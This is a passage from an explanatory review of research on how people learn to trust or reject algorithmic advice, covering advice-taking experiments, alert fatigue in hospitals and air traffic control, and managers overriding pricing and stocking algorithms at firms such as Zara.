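0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

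One wrong answer lowers it to 20%:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20

The advisor then needs four right answers in a row before the chance that it is good rises back above 50%. But this asymmetry depends on how hard the questions are. If good advisors are right only 40% of the time and poor ones 10%, a right answer raises the chance that an advisor is good from 50% to 80%, while a wrong one lowers it only to 40%. On hard questions, people should therefore change their opinion of an advisor more after a right answer than after a wrong one.

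The same arithmetic explains why obvious mistakes might matter so much. A competent advisor, whether a person or a program, should almost never get an easy question wrong, so one such error is strong evidence of incompetence. This inference is less safe for an algorithm, which can fail at something people find easy and still be excellent at the task at hand.

### A few cases can mislead

Even someone who draws exactly the right conclusion from each case can end up wrong about an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. The person tries the algorithm five times and will drop it if it is right three times or fewer, an apparent accuracy of 60% at most. The chance of at least two errors in five is

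1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.26

So about a quarter of people would drop an algorithm that is better than they are. The risk shrinks as they see more cases.

| Recommendations seen | Chance that the algorithm looks no better than 60% accurate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.1% |

First impressions can also be too favorable. In the example, 33% of people would see five right answers out of five and might think the algorithm perfect. They would keep using it, see later errors, and correct their opinion. People who stop using the algorithm can't correct their opinion this way if they can judge its advice only by following it. A group can therefore underuse a good algorithm even if its members have no bias against algorithms and their first impressions are accurate on average.

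People who are sceptical of an algorithm at the start and reject its recommendations may have fewer chances to learn how good they are, as Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*. In their experiment, participants repeatedly opened one of ten boxes with different average rewards and saw only the reward from the box they chose. They had to balance trying unfamiliar boxes against returning to the best one so far. Some got recommendations from a learning algorithm but made the final choice themselves.

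Six hundred people completed the experiment, which compared three versions of the algorithm that differed in how much they explored. All three improved people's choices despite early scepticism. People were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, but how closely its choices resembled their own made no difference. Bao and colleagues suggest that people may take consistent recommendations as a sign of expertise.

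A well-designed algorithm could be at a disadvantage because it has to explore most at the beginning, when it has the least information and people are forming their first impression of it.

### Advice over many rounds

Leffrang and colleagues tested whether people come to rely on an algorithm again after a bad start. In their online experiment, 87 people in Britain managed a city's flood protection, forecasting a river's level to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw advice from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their forecast and learned the true level. The advice was identical under both labels. It was badly wrong in the first round, when people lost about 30% of their tokens because of it, and good in the other nine.

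Between the first and second rounds, the weight on the algorithm's advice didn't fall reliably more than the weight on the expert's. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, or by 0.32 more after accounting for people's initial expectations. This is a large difference, since the average weight was 0.36. Leffrang and colleagues suggest that recent successes come to mind more easily than an old failure.

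The sample is too small to settle either point. The weight could have fallen immediately by as much as 0.3 more for the algorithm, so the result doesn't refute Prahl and Van Swol. The estimate of the later rise is also imprecise, and it depends on comparing one round with another. Leffrang and colleagues also calculated the weight from the size of each revision, regardless of its direction, so moving away from the advice counted as using it.

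Beside each forecast, the screen showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped participants forgive the first error. They could compare the first failure with a much longer record, which people who judge an algorithm from their own experience usually can't do.

Gill and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors to track how people reacted to an algorithm's advice from round to round. Players tend to fall into patterns, such as repeating a move that has just won, and an algorithm can learn to exploit these patterns. Each advised player chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation and could then switch. In the main part of the experiment, 88 students played 50 rounds with the algorithm's help against other students without it.

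When the algorithm's advice contradicted their first choice, players rejected it 49% of the time in the first 25 rounds and 51% in the last 25, so on average they did not learn to trust it more or less. Individual players did change, but in opposite directions. The half who rejected advice less often beat their opponents, while the other half did worse than theirs, and the gap between the two groups' rejection rates widened during the game.

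The table shows how often players rejected contradicting advice, grouped by what they did in the previous round and how it turned out.

| Previous round | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player followed the advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
| Player rejected the advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

Players who had rejected advice tended to reject it again. This is partly because some people reject advice more than others, but the pattern persists when Gill and colleagues compare each player only with himself or herself. Players were also more lenient toward themselves than toward the algorithm. When they had followed the algorithm, they were more likely to reject its next recommendation after a draw than after a win, but when they had relied on their own choice, a draw encouraged them as much as a win.

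Players also responded to how the option they had not chosen would have turned out, but only after a loss. Players who lost after following advice became more likely to reject the next recommendation if their own first choice would have won. Players who lost after rejecting advice became less likely to reject the next recommendation if the advice would have won.

Players reacted to wins and losses much more strongly than the evidence justified. Gill and colleagues calculate that always following the algorithm's advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round only from 30.8% to 35.2%. Because a player who followed it would still lose 31% of rounds, the advice would look almost the same as random recommendations. A player would need more than a thousand rounds to be reasonably sure that it was better than random, yet a single loss after following it raised the rejection rate by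 more than 20 percentage points compared with a win.

Gill and colleagues also found that the more often the algorithm's advice would have won in the first five rounds, the less players rejected it afterwards (correlation −0.29). Early errors were followed by more rejection, but this link was statistically reliable only when measured over the first 15 rounds or more. The study had no group with a human advisor, so it couldn't test whether players would have forgiven a person's errors more readily.

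People who were more familiar with algorithms rejected the algorithm's advice less. Players' results against the algorithm in an earlier stage did not predict how much they rejected its advice, so they apparently did not treat its skill as an opponent as evidence of its value as an advisor.

Inaccurate advice from an algorithm can lower people's confidence in their own judgement as well as in the algorithm, according to work by Chong and others cited by Gill and colleagues. If both fall together, the weight people give the advice may hardly change, because it depends on how they compare the two. In a field study by Lin, Kim and Tong, also cited by Gill and colleagues, patients with diabetes relied more on an algorithm's advice after their own errors, but not after the algorithm's.

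### Being right most of the time

When two advisors disagree, people have to decide whether to judge them by how often each gives the better recommendation or by how much their advice earns on average. Suppose one option pays $10 every time. Another pays $11 in nine rounds out of ten and loses $9 in the tenth, for an average of $9. An advisor who always recommends the second option gives the better recommendation in 90% of rounds, but people who follow that advice earn an average of $1 less per round than they would with the first option.

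*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants. In the first, people who had experience with a set of gambles gave advice about them. Their advice leaned toward the option that was better most of the time, even when its average payoff was lower. The other four studies paired this human advice with an algorithm's, and new participants chose repeatedly between gambles without knowing the odds. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others the one that was better most of the time.

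Participants consistently came to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, leaned further toward the option that was better most of the time. This often overturned their initial preference. The effect depended on how easily people could tell which advisor was better most of the time.

In these studies, an advisor's record mattered more than whether it was human, which suggests that a lasting preference for humans or algorithms may reflect the task more than people's attitudes. But people judged advisors by how often their advice won and gave too little attention to the size of the wins and losses. An algorithm that maximises average payoffs can therefore lose people's trust if it wins less often as a result. A system that warns of rare disasters has a similar problem, since ignoring its warnings is usually the right choice in hindsight.

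Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation could also account for this pattern. If each additional unit of loss bothers people less than the one before, they will give a rare large loss too little weight against many small gains.

### Paying for advice that doesn't help

Experience with an algorithm can also lead people to rely on it too much. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, charged people for advice on share prices and measured how much they would pay, how much they used the advice and whether it was worth the price. In the first experiment, 311 students in Osaka saw a year of prices for an unnamed company and forecast the price 30 days later. A forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error.

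After ten forecasts, participants stated the most they would pay for advice on the same questions, from 0 to 10 points. A computer drew a random price for each question, and participants bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than the amount they had stated. This method gives people a reason to be honest, because they may overpay if they overstate the advice's value and miss a good price if they understate it.

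Each participant could buy from only one source. The table shows the results for the first ten questions. The break-even offer is the highest offer at which buyers would not have lost points on average.

| Source of advice | Average offer | Average weight given to it | Change in forecasting points with advice | Change after paying | Break-even offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning algorithm | 4.97 | About 0.8 | +0.07 | −3.08 | 0 |
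| Average of 198 professional analysts | 4.21 | About 0.8 | +0.94 | −2.17 | 1.94 |
| Average of 233 students | 3.02 | 0.57 | +1.21 | −1.43 | 1.11 |

People offered the most for the algorithm's advice, which was the least accurate of the three. It barely improved their forecasts, and people who answered the questions a second time without it improved by 0.5 points. The weights are much higher than the 0.39 typical of advice experiments, but they are not directly comparable because Hanaki and colleagues included only people who bought the advice and left out the roughly 10% of answers with weights below 0 or above 1.

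Participants learned their scores after this first set and then made new offers for a second set. They still overpaid, especially for the algorithm. The design may have made learning difficult, because people who offered little bought less advice and so saw less of its performance. The detailed description of the algorithm's training might also have impressed participants.

Hanaki and colleagues addressed both problems in a second experiment with 201 people. Participants made a new offer in each of 20 rounds. After each round they saw how accurate the advice had been, even if they had not bought it, and how many points it had gained or lost them. Half the participants read only that the advice came from an "algorithm" or a "human expert". This shorter description did not lower their offers.

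The amounts people offered for advice fell over the 20 rounds but stayed too high. People's unaided forecasts improved by about two points between the first ten rounds and the last ten, which left less for any advisor to add. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm's advice no longer measurably improved forecasts, and people who bought it lost even more than before.

Participants in this experiment gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.6, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the expert's. This matches Önkal's finding that people rely more on experts than on statistical methods for share prices. But participants offered to pay similar amounts for both, so what people will pay for advice is a poor predictor of how they will use it.

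Share price forecasts make it especially hard to learn how good an advisor is, because prices are close to unpredictable over 30 days. A typical forecast in the experiment was off by 5 to 7%. An advisor that improves forecasts by one percentage point on average will still make many of them worse, so people can learn little about its quality in 20 rounds.

But noise can't explain all of the overpayment, because participants also saw the price of the advice and their net gain or loss after each round. They offered more for the algorithm's advice after it improved their forecasts, but repeated feedback on net gains and losses didn't change their offers. Participants seem to have considered whether the advice helped, but not whether it helped enough to justify the price.

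## Why do people stop responding to frequent alerts?

People respond less to frequent alerts partly because they can't deal with them all, but mainly, it seems, because they have learned that few of them matter. An alert is unrequested advice that usually interrupts another task. People can ignore it and carry on with that task, whereas a doctor weighing a diagnostic estimate still has to make a diagnosis.

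"Alert fatigue" is when people respond less to warnings as the warnings become more frequent or more often irrelevant. Researchers have proposed two main causes. One is overload, where people get more alerts than they have time or attention for and dismiss some without working out which are important. The other is learning, where people learn that most alerts are irrelevant and respond less even when they have time. More staff would help with overload but not with learning, while removing irrelevant alerts should help with both.

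*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that teams guarding computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them and said that 83% were false. Intensive care nurses face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, and studies of clinical alarms have found that between 85% and 99.4% are invalid.

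### Why most warnings are false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false warnings when the problem is rare. Suppose a system catches 90% of real cases and wrongly fires in 5% of the rest, and 1 case in 100 is real. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are real and trigger 90 warnings, while the other 9,900 trigger 495. The share of warnings that are right is

90 / (90 + 495) = 0.15

The share depends heavily on how common real cases are. The table shows the same system at work on rarer and more common problems.

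| Real cases | Share of warnings that are right | False warnings per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 556 |

True alerts can be even rarer in network security than in the last row. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

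Whether a warning that is right 15% of the time is worth checking depends on how serious the problem is. If people can't tell real warnings from false ones without checking, they need six or seven checks on average to find one real case. At five minutes each, that takes about half an hour, which is worth it to prevent a fatal drug reaction but perhaps not to correct a billing code.

People can often tell some false warnings from real ones. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. A doctor who could sort the 585 warnings perfectly would override 495 of them, or 85%, without harming anyone. A doctor who ignored every warning would override 100%, only 15 points more, but would miss all 90 real cases that the system caught.

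### Override rates in hospitals

Clinicians override alerts at a rate close to the perfect doctor's, but the rate alone can't show whether they override the right ones. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average, and the rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies.

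Researchers have had pharmacists or doctors review patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such judgements. The table gives the lowest and highest figures for five kinds of alert.

| Reason for the alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
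|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Patient's kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Patient's old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Clinicians seem to be mostly right to override allergy alerts, which often concern drugs that the patient has already tolerated. For drug interaction alerts, the studies' findings vary too widely to support any general conclusion. Careless reviewing is an unlikely explanation for this variation, because reviewers within the same study usually agreed with each other. But each study set its own criteria, and some hospitals' alerts are probably much better than others'.

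Some of these overrides appear to harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding an increase with inappropriate overrides. But these studies were observational, and only five of the 44 studies in the newer review assessed clinical outcomes.

Many of the alerts can be irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a hospital system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders in less than a year. Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share for all alerts was probably higher.

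The largest recent data set concerns infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein and warn staff about unusual settings. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All the researchers worked for Baxter, which makes medical devices. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions, and staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override.

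Even so, staff changed the settings after the remaining 3.6% of alerts, or about 136,000. Nobody knows how many of those changes prevented harm, but a hospital that switched off these warnings because of the override rate would lose all of those changes. The pumps also have limits that staff can't override, and these accounted for 68% of all the changes. But forcing people to comply has risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that was almost impossible to bypass and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

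Override rates are much lower for some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts issued between 2020 and 2024 for patients whose genes might make a common type of painkiller risky. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, and 40% in both the first year and the last. They overrode 4% in emergency departments and 52% in family and internal medicine.

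Clinicians seem to have had a specific reason for most of the overrides. They overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but the published counts imply a rate of about 4% when the patient had not. Alert fatigue would not explain such a large difference, since the same kind of warning appeared in both cases. Prior use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient, though, so some of these overrides may have been mistakes.

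A high override rate is therefore a poor measure of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would distinguish doctors who have stopped paying attention from those who never had a reason to follow the alerts.

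### Overload or irrelevance?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested rival explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted almost none of the drug alerts and 19% of the reminders.

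Their two hypotheses differ slightly from the causes described above. The first was overload, which included irrelevant alerts because people have to spend effort dismissing them. The alternative was desensitisation, in which any alert, however relevant, loses its effect through repeated exposure.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. About a quarter of reminders repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in this share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

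This pattern suggests that clinicians stop responding more because alerts are irrelevant than because their workload is heavy. If a clinician has already decided that a reminder doesn't apply to a patient, showing it again adds no information. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

However, the cause could run the other way. A reminder about a missing vaccination may keep returning until someone gives the vaccine, so clinicians who ignore reminders could get more of them and more repeats. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and could not rule this out. They also found that clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain if overload makes clinicians ignore them.

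They found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of the six new reminders they could follow over time showed an early peak in acceptance and then a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to settle the question. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

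Removing irrelevant alerts would lower the override rate even if nobody's behaviour changed, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show that people respond better when they get fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. In the earlier example, removing 300 of the 495 false warnings would lower the perfect doctor's override rate from 85% to 68%, although that doctor would respond to the same 90 warnings as before.

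Another possible explanation, which Ancker and colleagues mention, is probability matching, in which people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts turn out to be right. If 15% of warnings are right, someone who checked a random 15% of them would catch about 14 of the 90 real cases. They should instead check every warning they can't rule out, or none if checking isn't worth the effort.

People may dismiss even a relevant alert if it appears at a bad time. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a clinician who opens a patient's chart with a specific goal and says that updating the resuscitation plan at that moment "is not a priority". Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study also appeared as the clinician opened the record.

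### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Studies of clinical alerts mostly record what people do when an alert appears. But an alarm system's silence is also advice, because it implies that nothing is wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the system's silence "reliance". In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

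*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge left that range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 problems but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a problem. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 problems. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

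False alarms slowed people down, as expected. The third group took 1.69 seconds to respond after a correct alarm. The group with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds, and people with no alarm took 0.91 seconds. The third group apparently checked the gauge before responding, but still acted on 35% of the false alarms.

False alarms also made people rely less on silence, although in this group silence always meant that nothing was wrong. The students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but their joystick work suffered even during silence, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Misses had no such effect on compliance. The fourth group kept checking the gauge during silence, as it should have, but responded to alarms in 0.37 seconds.

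Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage people's trust in the whole system more than misses do, because a false alarm is immediately obvious while a miss may go unnoticed. But the third group also heard 72 alarms, compared with only 8 for the fourth, and the interruptions alone might have disturbed the third group's joystick work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots complied less with a traffic warning as it became more prone to false alerts, but did better at their flying task, which suggests that ignoring a poor alarm can free attention for other work.

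These experiments used students and unfamiliar tasks, whereas air traffic controllers have years of practice and can judge most conflicts for themselves on a radar screen. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft might come too close, to see whether false alerts had produced a "cry wolf" effect. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%.

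Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were for real conflicts or that these controllers responded more slowly. They had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert. People with good information of their own can safely ignore many alerts, because the alert is only a second check. There is less reason to think this is safe for conflicts that were hard to visualise, where controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts.

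The false-alert rate in this study was also modest. By comparison, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system over 11 months were false. With only two real alerts in that time, controllers would have almost no chance to learn that the system is ever right.

### Why trials of alerts can mislead

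A trial that shows alerts in only some cases can misjudge the effect of full use, because people's response may depend on how many alerts they see. In the court model from *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a judge's responsiveness (the probability of following a recommendation) changes with experience in one of three ways:

exposure: responsiveness = b + a × share of past cases with a recommendation

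limited capacity: responsiveness = b − a × share of past cases with a high-risk warning

low trust: responsiveness = b − a × share of past cases with a wrong recommendation

In this model, b is the judge's starting responsiveness and a is the strength of the effect. The exposure version assumes that judges like to treat cases consistently, so a judge who sees scores only occasionally may ignore them. In the capacity version, judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, even accurate ones. The low-trust version is the most similar to people learning that alerts are irrelevant, and it applies only where they find out which recommendations were wrong.

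The first two versions have opposite implications for a trial. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants in jail by 30 percentage points, and that each judge in a trial sees recommendations in a random half of their cases. Suppose also that half of all recommendations are high-risk warnings. The table uses invented values, where a is 0.4 in both versions, and b is 0.2 for exposure and 0.5 for capacity.

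| | Exposure | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness in the trial | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effect that the trial measures | 12 points | 12 points |
| Responsiveness when judges see every recommendation | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Effect of full use | 18 points | 9 points |

The trial gives the same result in both columns, but full use would have twice the effect in one as in the other. A better design would randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see recommendations in all their cases and others in none. That requires many judges, and the Wisconsin experiment that supplied data for the paper's simulations had only one. In those simulations, changing how cases were divided between judges altered the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for others. Because the simulations assume that judges behave as the model describes, they only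 show how large the problem could be.

Alerts can also go unanswered because staff, however willing, don't have the capacity to act on them all. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jonasson and colleagues (2024) show that enlarging a trial without adding staff can make a benefit harder to detect. Suppose a nurse can answer ten alerts a day, and a trial with 100 monitored patients produces ten a day. With 400 patients there are 40 alerts a day, but the nurse can still answer only ten. Having four times as many patients would normally halve the random error in the estimate, but the average benefit per patient has fallen to a quarter, so the effect is harder to detect than in the smaller trial.

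In their model, patients wait for help when staff are busy, and the delay reduces the benefit. They propose choosing the numbers of participants and staff together, using a rule from queueing theory that increases spare capacity with the square root of demand. The same congestion could explain why an alert system that worked in a small, well-staffed trial does little across a whole hospital, even if its predictions are just as accurate and staff haven't grown tired of the alerts.

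## When do managers and workers override recommendations?

Managers and workers override recommendations when they focus on a different measure of success from the one the algorithm maximises, when they know something it doesn't, or when following the recommendation means more work. In several companies, staff rejected about half of what an algorithm recommended. Letting staff override the algorithm lowered profits in one large field experiment and raised them in another, and in both the effect depended heavily on the product.

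### Clearance prices at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a tool that recommends clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara. Each season ends with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides every week which prices to cut and by how much. The tool forecasts demand and calculates which prices would bring in the most revenue over the whole sale, but managers can overrule it. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so it expected them to follow the tool without being required to.

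In Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers in the 34 countries where the company owned its shops accepted 61.0% of the prices recommended by a pricing tool. In the other 22 countries, where franchises owned the shops, managers accepted only 46.4%. Even these rates probably overstate the tool's influence, because at least half of its recommendations were to leave a price unchanged, and some managers who did so had presumably never planned to change it.

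When managers overrode the tool, they more often set a price below its recommendation than above it, especially in franchises, where they went lower in 38.5% of cases and higher in 15.1%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to how managers worked before the tool. Managers' weekly reports then showed stock and sales, and they usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock. The new tool still displayed stock and sales figures prominently.

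Selling all the stock can bring in less money than leaving some unsold. Suppose a country has 100 coats left. At €40 it would sell 70 and earn €2,800, while at €25 it would sell all 100 and earn €2,500. The tool would recommend €40, but a manager looking at a stock report would see 30 unsold coats. In the data, each additional week the stock would take to run out raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point, in both company-owned and franchise countries.

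Workload had opposite effects in countries with company-owned shops and countries with franchises. Before the tool was introduced, managers often simplified their job by merging two sets of products at one price, because Zara's rules then kept those products together for the rest of the sale. With the tool, each extra price to set within a type of clothing made managers of company-owned shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, as if they were still trying to make fewer decisions. It made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to override, though this effect is only just statistically significant.

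Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers left complicated problems to the tool. Managers of company-owned shops all worked at Zara's Spanish headquarters, where they may have felt a need to prove themselves in front of colleagues. The study didn't measure either motive.

Zara then changed the tool's display twice. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score, which divided clearance revenue by what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. In summer 2012 it showed managers their own score from the same week of the previous year next to the current one. Adherence in franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with company-owned stores. The score apparently had little influence on managers until they had something to compare it with.

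Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so there was no unchanged group for comparison. The benchmark was the company-owned countries, whose managers also saw the new display and had helped improve it. Franchise managers who had followed the tool least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Chance explains part of that pattern, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next, but this tendency can't explain the rise in the overall average.

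Revenue scores were also higher by winter 2013, but other things had changed in those three years. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* also reports that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. This could be because the overrides were mistakes, or because managers in weak markets both cut prices more and sold less. The pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good.

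### Extra work and old habits

Following a recommendation can take more effort than ignoring it. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, studied this problem with a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. His algorithm recommended which products to stock in each machine, then used each week's sales to improve its next recommendations. It raised revenue in simulations, but according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), it didn't in the field experiment because workers on average did not follow it.

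These workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but according to an earlier summary from HKUST (2022), they said they did not follow the advice mainly because it meant extra work. Workers who already performed well were more likely to ignore it. When workers did adopt the advice, they avoided using it on the busiest machines and concentrated on those with volatile sales. They may have wanted to try the algorithm where a mistake would cost less, or where they were least sure of their own choices.

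Kawaguchi also asked some workers to predict how well new products would sell. New products have no sales history, so he used these predictions as the algorithm's initial guesses. Workers then followed its recommendations somewhat more, and the increase was largest among high performers.

This result has two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished by the adherence rate. Workers may have been more willing to accept an algorithm that took account of their views. But an algorithm that starts from a worker's own prediction will also recommend more of what the worker would have chosen anyway, which raises adherence even if workers are no more open to advice.

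Habit was the main influence on whether sales staff at one company used an algorithm to book teachers for prospective students. They could choose a teacher themselves or press a button to have the algorithm choose. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues found that the staff used the algorithm for about 21% of bookings. Workers who had used it recently tended to use it again, but the share of their past bookings that led to a purchase made no measurable difference.

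In mid-2019 the company temporarily removed the manual option for 59 workers. The share of their bookings that led to a purchase didn't change significantly, so their earlier reluctance to use the algorithm had probably lost the company few sales. When the company restored the manual option, these workers used the algorithm 15 to 18 percentage points more often than colleagues who had been free to choose throughout.

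*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes a study of ride-hailing drivers who used an algorithm that recommended where to find passengers. Drivers followed it less when it contradicted their own experience of a place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else. Both are reasonable grounds for doubting a recommendation, but a driver's own experience may consist of only a few trips.

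### Do overrides pay?

The best way to measure the effect of overrides is to let staff make them as usual and then randomly decide which ones take effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, did this at an American car-parts retailer. An algorithm identified slow-selling products to remove from particular shops, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, usually to keep the product. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer honoured the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others.

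Overriding an algorithm's recommendations for car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But overrides increased profits by more than 23% for products new to the market (the growth stage). The overall effect was negative because most car parts are in a mature or declining stage, where the algorithm did better.

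Suppliers were a good source of information for the buyers about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The retailer's algorithm has no record of those sales, but the manufacturers do, and buyers told the researchers that they often discussed demand with suppliers. Once a part has been on the shelf for years, its sales history contains most of what a buyer could learn from them.

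Managers also override recommendations when they have little to add. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes research by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole on one product category at a car parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations, and about four in five of those overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. They were slightly more likely to override for new parts and parts with volatile demand, where their judgement improved decisions. So they had some sense of when the model was weak, but they overrode it too often in other cases.

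A later experiment in the same industry had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare parts chain change the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher than with automation alone. The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products.

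Most of the gains came from the products that had earned the most the year before. The top tenth of products accounted for 66% of the total benefit, and the top fifth for 97%. Merchants' changes slightly reduced profits on some of the less profitable products. Perhaps merchants took more care where more money was at stake.

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let v be the variance of the merchants' adjustments and c the covariance between those adjustments and the algorithm's errors, where an error is the forecast minus true demand. If merchants lower the forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, c is negative. Adjusting changes the variance of the forecast errors by

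v + 2c

The adjustments therefore help only if c is below −v/2. If merchants adjust at random, c is 0 and the adjustments only add noise. If they know something useful but also react to irrelevant things, c may be negative but still above −v/2. In the experiment, v was 2,361 and c was −2,065, so adjusting reduced the variance by about 1,768.

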